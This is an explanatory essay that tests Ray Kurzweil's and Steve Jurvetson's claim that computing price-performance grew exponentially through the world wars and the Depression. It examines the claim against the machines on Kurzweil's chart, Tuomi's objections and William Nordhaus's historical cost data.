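# Computing's exponential trend through wars and depressions, and the case for inevitability

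## What does the claim say, and what is it meant to prove?

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and futurist who built early text-reading machines for the blind and electronic music synthesizers, and who has published forecasts about computers and artificial intelligence (AI) since 1990. Much of his forecasting rests on one chart, which plots how much computing a fixed sum of money could buy, starting with the tabulating equipment of the 1890 United States census. On the chart, that amount grows by a factor of about a trillion in a century that included two world wars, the Great Depression and the Cold War. Kurzweil and others who use the chart hold that none of these events visibly affected the trend. This claim leads easily to the argument that computing's progress is inevitable, because if wars and economic collapse could not slow it, no government could either.

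Kurzweil put the claim most plainly in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (July 2009). He said he had placed many computers on one graph and found a smooth progression over 110 years, with no evidence of impact from the Depression, either world war or the Cold War. He called it "this inexorable progression in the power of computers". A looser version appears in the publicity for Transcendent Man, a documentary about him. In it, a speaker tells an audience that the curve "went through thick and thin, through war and peace", and lists the same wars and the Depression. The transcript doesn't name the speaker, but he is almost certainly Kurzweil, since he makes the same comparison with the computers of his student days that Kurzweil made in the museum interview. When he says the curve came through "unscathed", he is referring to the recession of the time, a smaller event than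 the others on the list.

Steve Jurvetson, then a partner in the venture capital firm DFJ, made a bolder version of the claim. It is easy to mistake for Kurzweil's own because the clip is titled *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (Stanford eCorner, 2009), but Jurvetson is the only speaker. He shows Kurzweil's chart and says that the Depression, the recessions and both world wars had no meaningful impact on the path of innovation. He sees "absolutely no coupling to the economy" and concludes that the pace of innovation is "exogenous to the economy", which in economists' usage means that its causes lie outside the economy. Kurzweil had reported in the interview that he could see no effect of the wars and the Depression, and Jurvetson went further by offering an explanation, that economic events do not drive the trend at all.

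Jurvetson was speaking during a recession, when an audience of would-be founders might expect innovation to dry up. He assured them that university laboratories were booming and that companies might find pent-up demand. His claim allows for slumps in the computer business. He acknowledged that companies come and go, and he has since granted that revenues, profits and rates of adoption can swing wildly while the long-run trend continues.

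### What the chart measures

The vertical axis shows price-performance, which is how much computing a fixed sum of inflation-adjusted money buys, usually measured in calculations per second per $1,000. A machine that performs 50 calculations a second and costs $10,000 scores 5. The chart includes only the machines with the best score of their date, which Jurvetson calls the price-performance leaders of their day, and leaves out hundreds with lower scores that would fall below the line. A claim about the chart therefore applies only to these leading machines and doesn't cover how many people owned one or what the average office used.

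Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each equal stretch of time, and the doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. Suppose $1,000 buys 1 calculation per second in some starting year, and that figure doubles every three years. It reaches 2 after three years, 4 after six, 32 after fifteen and 1,024 after thirty. On an ordinary chart, the fifteenth year sits at about 3 per cent of the final height, so growth looks flat in the first half and explosive in the second. On a logarithmic chart, equal distances on the vertical axis represent equal multiples, so the distance from 1 to 2 is the same as the distance from 512 to 1,024. The fifteenth year then sits halfway up, and the whole series forms a straight line.

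In symbols, if P₀ is the starting value and T the doubling time, then after t years

P(t) = P₀ × 2^(t/T), and so log₂ P(t) = log₂ P₀ + t/T.

The slope of the line is 1/T, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a line that bends upwards means the doubling time is shrinking.

In the same example, a war or a slump could affect the trend in three ways. If all progress stopped for three years and then resumed at the old pace, the level would change, and the new line would run parallel to the old one, permanently one doubling lower. If progress never stopped but the doubling time lengthened from three years to four, the slope would change, and the gap between the lines would keep growing. After twenty-four years the slower one would have reached 64 instead of 256. Progress could also dip and then recover fully, leaving no lasting difference. Kurzweil describes the general economy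 this way in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He treats recessions, including the Depression, as a fairly weak cycle on top of exponential growth, after which the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been anyway. "No impact" can mean no dip, no lasting loss or no change of pace, and people who repeat the claim seldom specify which.

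### Moore's law and the law of accelerating returns

Many people know the exponential growth of computing as Moore's law, after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel. Moore's law is narrower than Kurzweil's claim. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a book chapter critical of Kurzweil, recounts that Moore observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a silicon chip was doubling every year, and that ten years later he revised the interval to two years. His observation covers only transistors on chips, so it does not apply to the 1930s, before chips existed.

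To extend the trend back to the 1930s, Kurzweil (2001) measures computing speed per dollar instead of counting transistors. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he argues that speed per dollar matters more because it also captures improvements in design, such as letting a processor work on several instructions at once. He then plots 49 calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century and sorts them into five successive kinds of hardware, which he calls "paradigms": electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits, the only paradigm that Moore's law describes.

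Kurzweil calls the pattern across all five paradigms the law of accelerating returns. He holds that each paradigm follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a levelling off as engineers use up its possibilities, and that growth continues because another paradigm takes over. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, gives vacuum tubes as the example. Engineers shrank them through the 1950s until they could make them no smaller and still hold a vacuum. By then, around 1960, transistors had already found a niche in portable radios. He argues that the levelling off helps cause the next paradigm's growth by drawing research money towards it. The underlying feedback is that better computers help people design the next ones.

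The word "accelerating" refers to a further feature of the data as Kurzweil reads them. His 49 points did not form a straight line on the logarithmic plot. They curved upwards, which means that the doubling time was falling. He put it at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by about 2000. He also fitted a formula to the twentieth-century data, in which S stands for calculations per second per $1,000:

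log₁₀ S = 6.00 × (20.40 / 6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00

This is a double exponential, growth whose rate also grows exponentially. The doubling time it implies is about 2.8 years in 1930, 2.0 in 1958 and 1.2 in 2000, close to the round numbers in his prose. The formula's only input is the calendar year. It has no term for investment, war, the business cycle or public policy, so anyone who forecasts with it assumes that these either do not matter or will average out.

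### From a forecast to a law

The claim took shape over more than thirty years. In his first book on the subject, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil forecast that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, which happened in 1997. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he forecast that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse in writing so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person. He also discussed three-dimensional molecular computing there as the successor to the integrated circuit, and he counts it as the sixth paradigm.

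Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had also charted a century of computing power per dollar in his book *Mind Children* (1988), and he too wanted to estimate when machines would match the brain. Kurzweil's 2001 essay refers to Moravec's view that efficient simulations of brain regions need about a thousand times less computation than the neurons could in theory perform.

The 2001 essay has the chart, the five paradigms, the doubling times and the formula, but not the claim about history. Kurzweil writes there that every point on the curves stands for "an intense human drama of innovation and competition", and finds it remarkable that such chaos produces smooth trends, but he never argues that the curve was unaffected by the wars or the Depression. The 2005 appendix mentions the Depression, but as a passing cycle in the wider economy. By the 2009 interview he was applying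 the point to computing itself.

Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, returns to a more limited chart. He defines the law as the tendency of information technologies to get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. His graph runs from 1939 to 2023 and covers only programmable computers, which he says keeps the machines comparable. It therefore leaves out the First World War and the Depression, although he adds in a note beside it that approximate figures for earlier devices carry the trend back to at least the 1880s. He also now gives a different doubling time, about sixteen months. This agrees with his statement that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, which is between thirteen and fourteen doublings in eighteen years.

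The chart matters to Kurzweil because he uses it to date his predictions. He estimates how many calculations per second a human brain performs, then reads off the chart when $1,000 will buy that many. He expects the Singularity, his term for the point at which people merge with AI and expand their intelligence beyond present comprehension, in about 2045. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the forecast by AI Impacts, a group that studies predictions about AI, traces that date to his hardware forecast that by the mid-2040s the computing capacity produced each year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. He acknowledges that software is a separate requirement.

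Exponential growth also makes these dates hard to shift. In 2001, Kurzweil answered the objection that neurons may be far more complicated than he assumes. If he had underestimated the brain by a factor of a thousand, he calculated, the date would slip by about nine years; by a factor of a million, seventeen years; by a factor of a billion, around twenty-four. Errors that would invalidate most forecasts would delay this one by only a decade or two, provided that the growth continues. The argument therefore depends on whether anything could interrupt that growth, and its evidence that nothing would is that the trend continued undisturbed through both world wars and the Depression.

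### The argument in steps

Put together from these statements, the argument runs as follows.

1. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown exponentially since about 1890.
2. The two world wars, the Depression and the Cold War left no mark on that growth.
3. The growth therefore does not depend on outside events.
4. If shocks of that size could not bend the trend, deliberate policy cannot bend it either.
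5. Restraint, meaning a decision by firms, states or researchers to slow, limit or forgo a technology, is therefore futile.

Kurzweil asserts the first two steps, and Jurvetson adds the third. Neither man explicitly uses the wars and the Depression to argue for the last two. Kurzweil comes closest in his 2001 essay, where he writes that to stop the progress of ever more intelligent machines, people "would have to repeal capitalism and every visage of economic competition". His reason is commercial. A slightly better product sells, a company that fails to keep up goes out of business, and millions of small advances each have their own economic justification. This is a separate argument for the fourth step, and it could hold even if the Depression had disrupted the trend.

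His position on restraint is more moderate than the fifth step. He accepts narrow prohibitions, for instance on devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment, but he rejects giving up whole fields such as nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), which he calls the "inevitable end result" of a general trend towards miniaturization. People who cite the curve to argue against any attempt to slow AI are claiming more than he did in 2001.

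"Inevitable" has two meanings here. In the weaker sense, a technology will arrive eventually: if one laboratory or country does not build it, another will, perhaps a generation later. In the stronger sense, nobody can change when or how it arrives. Kurzweil's writing contains both. In his 2001 essay he wrote of the "inevitable emergence" of computers that match and then far exceed the human brain, a phrase that names no date. His forecasts do name dates, and in the 2009 interview he took some pride in having kept to 2029 for human-level machine intelligence. Yet he also wrote in 2001 that the story of the twenty-first century "has not yet been written", and he called for regulation and technical safeguards, so he thought people could affect how the technology turns out. The difference matters most to someone who wants to delay a dangerous technology by ten years to make it safer, because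 only the stronger sense rules out that delay.

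## Which machines stand behind the chart?

The first two steps of that argument depend on the machines on the chart, and very few of them date from the years that matter most. Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* prints the whole list of 49 "notable computing machines", dated from 1900 to 1998, and sorts them by hardware. Five are mechanical, three use relays (switches worked by an electromagnet), eleven use vacuum tubes, twelve use separate transistors and eighteen use integrated circuits.

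### From a machine to a point

To place a machine on the chart, someone estimates how many calculations it performed each second, converts its price into the money of one fixed year, and divides the speed by the price in thousands of dollars. Each step involves judgement, as in the case of ENIAC, an electronic computer the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army in the 1940s. *CPU Performance*, a table of historical computers, gives its price as $487,000. American consumer prices rose about eightfold between 1946 and 1998, which makes that roughly $4 million in 1998 money. ENIAC could do about 5,000 additions a second, which gives a score of about 1.2 calculations per second per $1,000. It could do fewer than 400 multiplications a second, which gives a score below 0.1.

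Kurzweil's inputs may differ, but his fitted formula gives about 0.3 for 1946, which is between the results from adding and multiplying. Those two results for ENIAC differ by a factor of about 13, or nearly four doublings. The formula rises by about fourteen powers of ten over the century, so on a chart covering that range, switching methods would move ENIAC by less than a tenth of the chart's height.

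People who compile such data therefore have to decide what counts as a calculation. The economist William Nordhaus, whose measurements start earlier than Kurzweil's, converts every machine's speed to "standard operations", a weighted mixture of additions and multiplications, according to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*. The conversion is hardest for the oldest machines. Herman Hollerith's punched-card tabulator, which processed the 1890 US census, could only count the people in given categories, according to Nordhaus's working paper *The Progress of Computing*. In a government test in 1889 it read 10,491 cards in five and a half hours, or about one every two seconds, which is not obviously comparable to ENIAC's speed.

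Kurzweil fitted a fourth-order polynomial, a smooth curve with five adjustable numbers, to the points. He chose it to avoid forcing the data into a straight line, but the result was nearly straight anyway, which is good evidence that growth was roughly exponential over the century as a whole. The curve is too smooth to show a setback of a few years, so any evidence about wars and slumps has to come from the points themselves.

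Kurzweil redrew the chart for his 2005 book. *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, the list of his sources for the chart, cites magazine articles, online computer museums, general histories and two sets of figures from Hans Moravec. Judging by their titles, none of these is a price list or trade catalogue for office machinery, where the prices of early calculators would appear.

AI Impacts notes that much of Nordhaus's data comes from Moravec's 1988 book, so the charts of Moravec, Nordhaus and Kurzweil agree partly because they share data. In a figure from *Robot*, Moravec (1998) plotted 150 computers and described a thousandfold gain in calculating speed between 1900 and 1940, then a millionfold gain between 1940 and 1980. That is a doubling about every four years before 1940 and every two years after. He wrote that the pace quickened when electronic computers appeared during the Second World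 War, whereas Kurzweil, with overlapping data, saw no effect of the war.

### The thirteen machines before 1950

Thirteen of Kurzweil's 49 machines are dated before 1950. The table gives each machine's date on his list, its maker and the terms on which a customer could obtain it. His printed list shows only names, dates and types of hardware, so the last column indicates the scale using the value of his 2001 formula for that year, in calculations per second per $1,000, rather than the machine's own figure.

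| Date | Machine | Maker | Terms for a customer | Formula's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Analytical Engine | Charles Babbage (design only) | None: nobody completed it | 0.00001 |
| 1908 | Hollerith Tabulator | Tabulating Machine Company | Rental | 0.00004 |
| 1911 | Monroe Calculator | Monroe | Sale | 0.00007 |
| 1919 | IBM Tabulator | Computing-Tabulating-Recording Company, renamed IBM in 1924 | Rental | 0.0004 |
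| 1928 | National Ellis 3000 | Ellis, later part of National Cash Register | Sale | 0.003 |
| 1939 | Zuse 2 | Konrad Zuse, Germany | None: prototype | 0.05 |
| 1940 | Bell Calculator Model 1 | Bell Telephone Laboratories | None: one machine for its own staff | 0.06 |
| 1941 | Zuse 3 | Konrad Zuse, Germany | None: prototype | 0.08 |
| 1943 | Colossus | British codebreakers | None: military secret | 0.14 |
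| 1946 | ENIAC | University of Pennsylvania | None: one machine for the US Army | 0.3 |
| 1948 | IBM SSEC | IBM | None: one machine, which IBM kept | 0.6 |
| 1949 | BINAC | Eckert-Mauchly Computer Corporation | One machine, to order for an aircraft maker | 0.9 |
| 1949 | EDSAC | University of Cambridge | None: one machine for the university | 0.9 |

No machine on the list dates from the First World War. The nearest are the Monroe calculator of 1911 and the tabulator of 1919. The only machine from the Depression decade of 1929 to 1939 is Zuse's second, dated 1939, the year war began in Europe. Four machines, including that one, date from 1939 to 1945. The formula rises about sixteenfold between 1928 and 1939, but the list has no machine from the years in between to check it against.

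The four machines in the table from 1908 to 1928 were ordinary commercial products that an office could rent or buy. The next machine that a company offered to customers generally was the Univac 1 of 1951. For the 23 years between, which include the Depression, the Second World War and the start of the Cold War, the chart relies on prototypes and machines built for a single user.

The price of a desk calculator covers its share of design, manufacture and selling, spread over thousands of customers, and competition limits it. A prototype has only a cost, which nobody tested against what another buyer would have paid. Whoever compiles the chart must decide whether that cost includes the engineers' salaries, the failed designs, and donated parts or labour.

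Colossus, which the British built to break German ciphers, raises further difficulties. Kurzweil's glossary says that it and nine similar machines ran in parallel. *Historical Perspective*, a survey of early computers, points out that it could do only codebreaking. It stayed secret until 1970, and Rojas and Hashagen add in *The First Computers* that only a small circle of insiders knew its design until Tony Sale led the building of a working replica. Zuse's machines were not secret in the same way, but he left no documentation that others could use, and the examples in German museums are his own reconstructions. Any figure for these machines in calculations per second per $1,000 therefore relies on estimates of both speed and cost.

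A defender of Kurzweil can reply that gaps between the points matter little if the machines on either side fall on the same trend line. If the Depression had permanently set computing back, the machines of the 1940s should fall below the line through the calculators of the 1910s and 1920s. This is a fair way to use so few points, but it depends on trustworthy scores on both sides of the gap, and every score after 1928 comes from a machine without a market price.

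### Keeping only the leaders

In 1999 Kurzweil called the machines on his original list "notable". The rule that each must be the best machine of its date came later, and the list breaks it in several places. Ten years have two machines each, such as 1977, which has the Cray I, a supercomputer, and the Apple II, a home computer. Only one machine can offer the most computing per dollar at any moment, so unless one overtook the other within the year, at least ten of the 49 were not leaders.

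Jurvetson states the strict rule in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), a post on his website that he later updated, and Kurzweil's 2024 chart follows it too. In Jurvetson's 2024 version, on steve.blog, the rule excludes everything Intel has made in the past fifteen years, though the ordinary office computer had an Intel processor for most of that time. The chart's recent points are graphics processors and chips designed for neural networks.

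The rule is sensible because the best machine available shows what engineers could do, whereas the average machine also reflects what people bought. A bad calculator from 1935 doesn't show how far the technology had advanced by then.

Kurzweil's list can leave out famous machines because it includes only the leaders. *CPU Performance* gives the price of the Harvard Mark I, a giant electromechanical calculator from 1944, as $442,686. That is close to ENIAC's price, but the same table rates ENIAC as more than a hundred times faster, so only ENIAC needs to appear. Moravec's 150 computers include some slower machines, and he notes that the scores in his list spread less widely in the 1990s, probably because competition was driving the weaker machines out more quickly.

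A chart that plots only record-setting machines cannot show a decline. Suppose that the best machine of 1929 scored 100, and that the firms that made it went bankrupt, so that the best machine anyone could buy in 1933 scored 60. A chart of all machines would show the drop, but a chart of records would leave out the 1933 machine and add no point until a machine scored above 100. If that took until 1939, the chart would have a ten-year gap, and a line joining its points would still slope upwards.

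A severe setback therefore looks the same on the chart as a period when nobody happened to record a good machine. The selection rule alone prevents any war or slump from appearing as a drop, though how large a gap the line could hide is a separate question.

### Tuomi's objections and Kurzweil's reply

Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher who had already written a sceptical history of Moore's law, challenged the data in Kurzweil's chart. He pointed out that it puts Babbage's Analytical Engine at about 1900, although nobody ever built it. He disputed the price Kurzweil used for the IBM 7090, a transistor computer from 1959. He also argued that early machines rarely ran at their theoretical speed, so scores based on that speed overstate their performance.

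Kurzweil's own writing and sources support the first objection. In the glossary of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he dates the Analytical Engine to the 1840s and says it "never worked". Mark Brader's *A Chronology of Digital Computing Machines (to 1952)*, one of the sources Kurzweil names for his 2005 chart, records that a committee looked into completing the engine in 1879 and concluded that this was impossible with Babbage dead. Nordhaus writes in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) that nobody built either of Babbage's engines in his lifetime.

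The engine never had a price or a measured speed, and 1900 is not when it was designed. The choice is odd because real machines were available. Brader's chronology lists the Comptometer, a key-driven calculator that Dorr Felt built in Chicago in 1885, and the Hollerith tabulators of 1890.

In his 2003 reply, Kurzweil said that removing the two disputed points, the IBM 7090 and the Analytical Engine, barely changes the trend. He is right about the chart as a whole. The list has five other machines from 1958 to 1960, so removing the IBM 7090 changes almost nothing, and the Analytical Engine is one of 49 points.

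The reply is much weaker for the years before the Second World War. The IBM 7090 has no bearing on them, and the Analytical Engine is one of only five points. Simple arithmetic shows how much it matters. When someone fits a straight line by least squares, the standard method, an error in one point changes the slope by

change in slope = error × (x − x̄) / Σ(x − x̄)²,

where x is that point's date, x̄ is the average date, and the sum runs over all the points. On a logarithmic chart, a tenfold error counts as 1. The formula needs only the dates of the machines, which Kurzweil's list provides.

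A tenfold error in the 1900 point could alter the prewar growth rate by a third. The five prewar machines have an average date of 1913.2, and their squared distances from it add up to 458.8, so the error changes the slope by 13.2 / 458.8, or about 0.029 powers of ten a year. Kurzweil's formula rises by about 0.088 powers of ten a year between 1900 and 1928. With all 49 machines, the same error changes the slope by about 0.0026 a year, which is less than 2 per cent of the average rate for the century. A tenfold error is quite possible for a machine that nobody ever ran or bought, since even ENIAC's figure changes by more than that depending on whether it is measured by addition or multiplication.

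Without the Analytical Engine, the chart has four points before 1939, covering twenty years: two tabulators, a desk calculator and an accounting machine. One could still draw a rising line through them, and office machines probably did improve over those years. But four points are too few to show whether the improvement was steady, and none falls during the war or the slump.

Removing two points does not resolve Tuomi's remaining objection, because it applies to every early machine. Its effect depends on how the gap between theoretical and actual speed changed over time. If every machine on the chart ran at half its theoretical speed, the whole line would move down by one doubling and its slope would stay the same. If early machines fell further short than later ones, the chart overstates the early scores and understates the growth that followed, which would favour Kurzweil's general claim.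 But the gap probably also varied among early machines. A desk calculator is limited by how fast a clerk can enter numbers, whereas a tabulator reads them from cards. Such differences scatter the points, which makes a real pause of a few years harder to detect.

### Where the later charts begin

Kurzweil's 2024 chart starts in 1939 and includes only programmable computers. This deals with much of Tuomi's criticism, because it removes both the Analytical Engine and the tabulators. It also removes the other prewar points, so the chart loses all four of its ordinary commercial machines.

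Starting the chart in 1939 also weakens its evidence on the Second World War. Judging whether a shock changed a trend requires knowing the trend before the shock, and the war in Europe began in the chart's first year. The early points show that computing improved quickly during and after the war, but they cannot show whether it improved faster or more slowly than it would have in peacetime. Moravec, who had data from before 1940, thought it had sped up. Kurzweil still claims a longer trend, but he now supports it in the note beside the chart instead of in the chart itself.

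Jurvetson, by contrast, has kept the early machines. His 2009 post already included a tabulator from the 1890 census, older than anything on Kurzweil's 1999 list, and *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023) kept the electromechanical calculators. In his 2024 update, he extends the span to 128 years, reports a total improvement of a factor of 10²¹, and advises businesses to plan on another twenty years of such growth. The last data point is his forecast of what a chip from the company Mythic would achieve in 2026 if Mythic moved to a newer manufacturing process.

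An 1890 tabulator helps Jurvetson's case because it is a real machine with a measured speed and it lengthens the record before 1914. But it is not evidence of what happened between 1914 and 1918 or between 1929 and 1938. For those years he would need prices and speeds from the firms then selling calculators and tabulators.

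## How fast did computing improve before 1945?

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, collected such prices and speeds. For *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, he and Eric Weese, also of Yale, searched historical sources for 32 technologies from before 1940. Nordhaus combined these with later data in a series of 253 devices, from pencil-and-paper arithmetic to the personal computers of 2006. His earlier draft, the 2002 version of *The Progress of Computing*, lists a 1924 digest of business machines and a 1940 office-machine research service among its sources. Kurzweil's sources seem to lack trade records of this sort.

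Nordhaus found that computing improved slowly until the Second World War and then extremely fast, and that the change most likely came in 1944. The early data are limited, because he considers the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12 of the 32 older technologies.

### Measuring machines against a clerk

Nordhaus scores every device against a person calculating by hand. Someone who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds, and multiply two in 80 seconds, has a computing power of 1. To turn a machine's arithmetic speeds into a score, he uses a formula of Moravec's:

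power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

The numerator is an estimate of the information, in bits, that one operation delivers. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming a machine does seven additions for every multiplication. For the clerk, a five-digit number is about 16.6 bits long, and Nordhaus allows 3.3 bits of memory, or one decimal digit. The numerator is 6 + 1.7 + 8.3 = 16.0 and the denominator is (49 + 80)/8 = 16.1, so the score is almost exactly 1.

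For machines built before the war, Nordhaus's performance score depends largely on addition time, because virtually all commercial machines only added. If a machine could not multiply, he assumes that its operator multiplied by repeated addition. From about 1944 he relies on broader measures, such as instructions per second and an index by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation that also counts input and output time. For recent computers he uses timed tests on standard programs.

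His cost figure includes the expense of running a machine as well as its price. He charges 10 per cent of the price a year for interest and 10 per cent for depreciation, and spreads the total over 2,000 hours of use. On that basis, a Burroughs adding machine that sold for $359 in 1905 cost about 4 cents an hour. The running costs implied by the 2002 data come to about 17 cents an hour, roughly the pay of the "eight dollar a week clerk" in a Burroughs booklet of 1909. Most of the cost of a calculation in 1905 was therefore the clerk's time, which Kurzweil's measure, calculations per second per $1,000, leaves out.

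### Slow gains, then a break

Nordhaus first compared the median device of each period with that of the next. From the late nineteenth century to the period 1900–39, computing power grew by 2.4 per cent a year and its unit cost fell by 1.1 per cent a year. From the 1940s to the 1950s, power grew by 47.2 per cent a year and unit cost fell by 38.9 per cent a year.

These are logarithmic rates. A rate r multiplies a quantity by e^r each year and doubles it in 0.693/r years, so a rate of 47.2 per cent is an increase of about 60 per cent a year. Before the war, power was doubling every 29 years and cost was halving every 63. In the later comparison, power doubled in about a year and a half and cost halved in less than two years.

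Computing speed began to improve rapidly before cost did. Between 1900–39 and the 1940s, median computing power grew by 19 per cent a year, but cost fell by only 5.3 per cent a year, because the early electronic computers were very expensive as well as very fast.

Nordhaus judged that the prewar gains, at around 3 per cent a year, were probably close to the average for the whole economy. Calculator production grew much faster. He estimated that manufacturers built 6,700 calculating devices in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s. The computing power available per hour worked in the United States rose about a thousandfold between 1900 and the middle of the century. Much of the prewar growth therefore came from offices buying more machines, since value for money improved only modestly.

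A median can shift merely because a period happens to contain more large machines than small ones, so Nordhaus also fitted a spline regression, a chain of straight lines joined end to end:

ln(cost) = a + b₀ × year + b₁₉₄₅ × max(0, year − 1945) + … + b₁₉₉₅ × max(0, year − 1995)

Each added term is zero until its date and then grows by one a year, so its coefficient measures how much the slope changes at that date. Nordhaus let the slope change every ten years from 1945 and fitted the equation to 235 observations. Adding up the coefficients gives the rate for each period, and the halving times in the table come from these rates.

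| Period | Annual fall in the cost of computing (logarithmic, per cent) | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1945 | 0.6 | More than a century |
| 1945–55 | 45.1 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | 42.5 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 36.3 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | 21.6 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | 74.3 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8 | 1.1 years |

The prewar slope has a standard error of 1 percentage point, larger than the slope itself, so the data are consistent with no improvement in cost. The change in slope at 1945 is almost seven times its standard error. A three-year doubling would need cost to fall by 23 per cent a year, which is more than twenty standard errors from Nordhaus's prewar estimate. That comparison allows only for scatter around the line, so it would not reveal a mistake that affected all the old machines in the same direction.

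Nordhaus chose 1945 as a joint himself, so the spline cannot date the break. For that he used a Chow test, which compares one line through all the data with two separate lines, before and after a candidate date:

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/k] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(n − 2k)]

Here S is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₁ and S₂ are the sums around the two separate lines, n is the number of observations, and k is the number of coefficients in each line. A large F means that two lines fit much better than one. A researcher can try each year in turn to find the best-fitting break. Nordhaus's best date was 1944, but he could not separate it from neighbouring years with much confidence, so the break could have come shortly before or after the war ended.

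Nordhaus changed his measure of performance at about the same date, and a change of measure can create a break where none existed. This is unlikely to be the explanation, because his index grew at very nearly the same rate as simple addition speed between 1900 and 1978. Counting additions alone therefore gives much the same history.

Nordhaus also had a colleague, Ray Fair, run 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a Dell personal computer. The Dell was 470 billion times as fast as a person by Moravec's formula and 410 billion times as fast by Nordhaus's index, which he had linked together from several measures.

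The postwar figures also don't fit Kurzweil's formula, in which improvement speeds up steadily. The cost of computing fell by 45 per cent a year after the war, by 22 per cent a year between 1975 and 1985, and then by 74 per cent a year. Nordhaus places the slowdown in the 1970s. Kurzweil's formula gives a doubling time of about 1.5 years in 1980, whereas Nordhaus's rate implies about 3.2 years.

The slowdown is less certain than the accelerations at 1945 and 1985, which are the only changes clearly distinguishable from chance. The medians do show a slower pace from the 1960s onwards, but Nordhaus could not determine when the slowdown began or what caused it.

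### The gap between Kurzweil and Nordhaus

Kurzweil gave a doubling time of three years for 1910 to 1950. At that rate, computing would have doubled 13 times in the 39 years from 1900 to 1939, improving about 8,000-fold. His formula, in which growth starts more slowly, gives about 4,700-fold. Nordhaus's prewar rates, compounded continuously over the same period, give an improvement of about 1.5-fold in cost (1.1% a year) and 2.5-fold in power (2.4% a year).

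Kurzweil could object that Nordhaus's figures describe typical machines, while the chart is meant to show only the best. The 2002 version of *The Progress of Computing* allows a test of this, because its appendix lists each machine's price, speed and cost. Among the machines available in 1900, the lowest total cost per unit of computing, in 1996 dollars, was $3,600, for a calculator that Odhner introduced in 1874. A tabulator that could add lowered this to $889 in 1907, and no machine in the appendix was cheaper until the Atanasoff-Berry Computer, an early electronic machine, reached $322 in 1942. The best machine therefore improved about fourfold between 1900 and 1939, with all of the gain coming by 1907.

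Leaving out the operator's wage brings the measure closer to Kurzweil's. The best machine's cost per unit then falls from $585 for the Odhner to $117 for a Victor adding machine of 1919, a fivefold gain. Oddly, a clerk working by hand is then cheaper than every machine in the appendix until 1956, because the measure counts only a dollar's worth of equipment and nothing for the clerk's time.

Looking only at the best machines raises the prewar gain from 1.5–2.5 times to 4–5 times. That still leaves a gap of roughly a thousandfold, and Kurzweil's choice of early machines may account for much of it. Three of them, the Monroe calculator, the IBM tabulator of 1919 and the National Ellis 3000, also appear in the 2002 appendix, with speeds that Nordhaus took unchanged from Moravec. On these figures, the IBM tabulator cost $20,000 and was barely faster than a clerk, while the 1907 tabulator cost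 $2,500 and was nearly fifty times as fast.

The IBM tabulator's figures work out to about 0.0003 calculations per second per $1,000, close to the 0.0004 that Kurzweil's formula gives for 1919. He listed Moravec among the sources for his 2005 chart, so he may well have used the same numbers. If so, his trend starts from a machine far behind the frontier, which makes the later growth look steeper.

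From the IBM tabulator of 1919 to Colossus in 1943, the machine price of a unit of computing falls by a factor of about 970, halving every 2.4 years. Starting instead from the Victor, also from 1919, the price falls by only 15 per cent. With the operator's wage included, the best machine available in 1919 was still the 1907 tabulator, and Colossus was about 7.5 times better. Colossus's speed and price are also Moravec's figures, so these ratios are rough, but they show how much a prewar growth rate depends on the choice of the first machine.

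Nordhaus's method can also understate progress. According to the 2002 appendix, a 1935 Marchant calculator added no faster than the 1905 Burroughs but multiplied five times as fast. It received a lower score because Nordhaus based the score on addition speed alone. An office that mostly multiplied would have seen a large improvement that his figures miss. But even with five times the Burroughs's score, the Marchant's total cost per unit would be about $1,270, still higher than the 1907 tabulator's.

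### Other estimates and their errors

Other estimates of prewar growth fall between these two. Moravec's 1998 chart implies a doubling about every four years. AI Impacts reviewed several series and called growth before the 1940s "ambiguous and small". One of those series, by Rieber and Muehlhauser, rises by 2.4 powers of ten in 48 years, or a doubling every six years. They extended a dataset that came largely from Moravec, so their estimate does not independently confirm his.

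To make the estimates comparable, the table applies each growth rate to 39 years. The rows for the best machine instead compare the best one available in 1900 with the best in 1939.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Gain, 1900–39 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, three-year doubling | 3 years | 8,000-fold |
| Kurzweil, 2001 formula | Falls from 4.1 to 2.5 years | 4,700-fold |
| Moravec | 4 years | 840-fold |
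| Rieber and Muehlhauser, in AI Impacts | 6 years | 90-fold |
| Nordhaus 2002, best machine, price alone | 17 years | 5-fold |
| Nordhaus 2002, best machine, with running costs | 19 years | 4-fold |
| Nordhaus 2007, median power | 29 years | 2.5-fold |
| Nordhaus 2007, median cost | 63 years | 1.5-fold |

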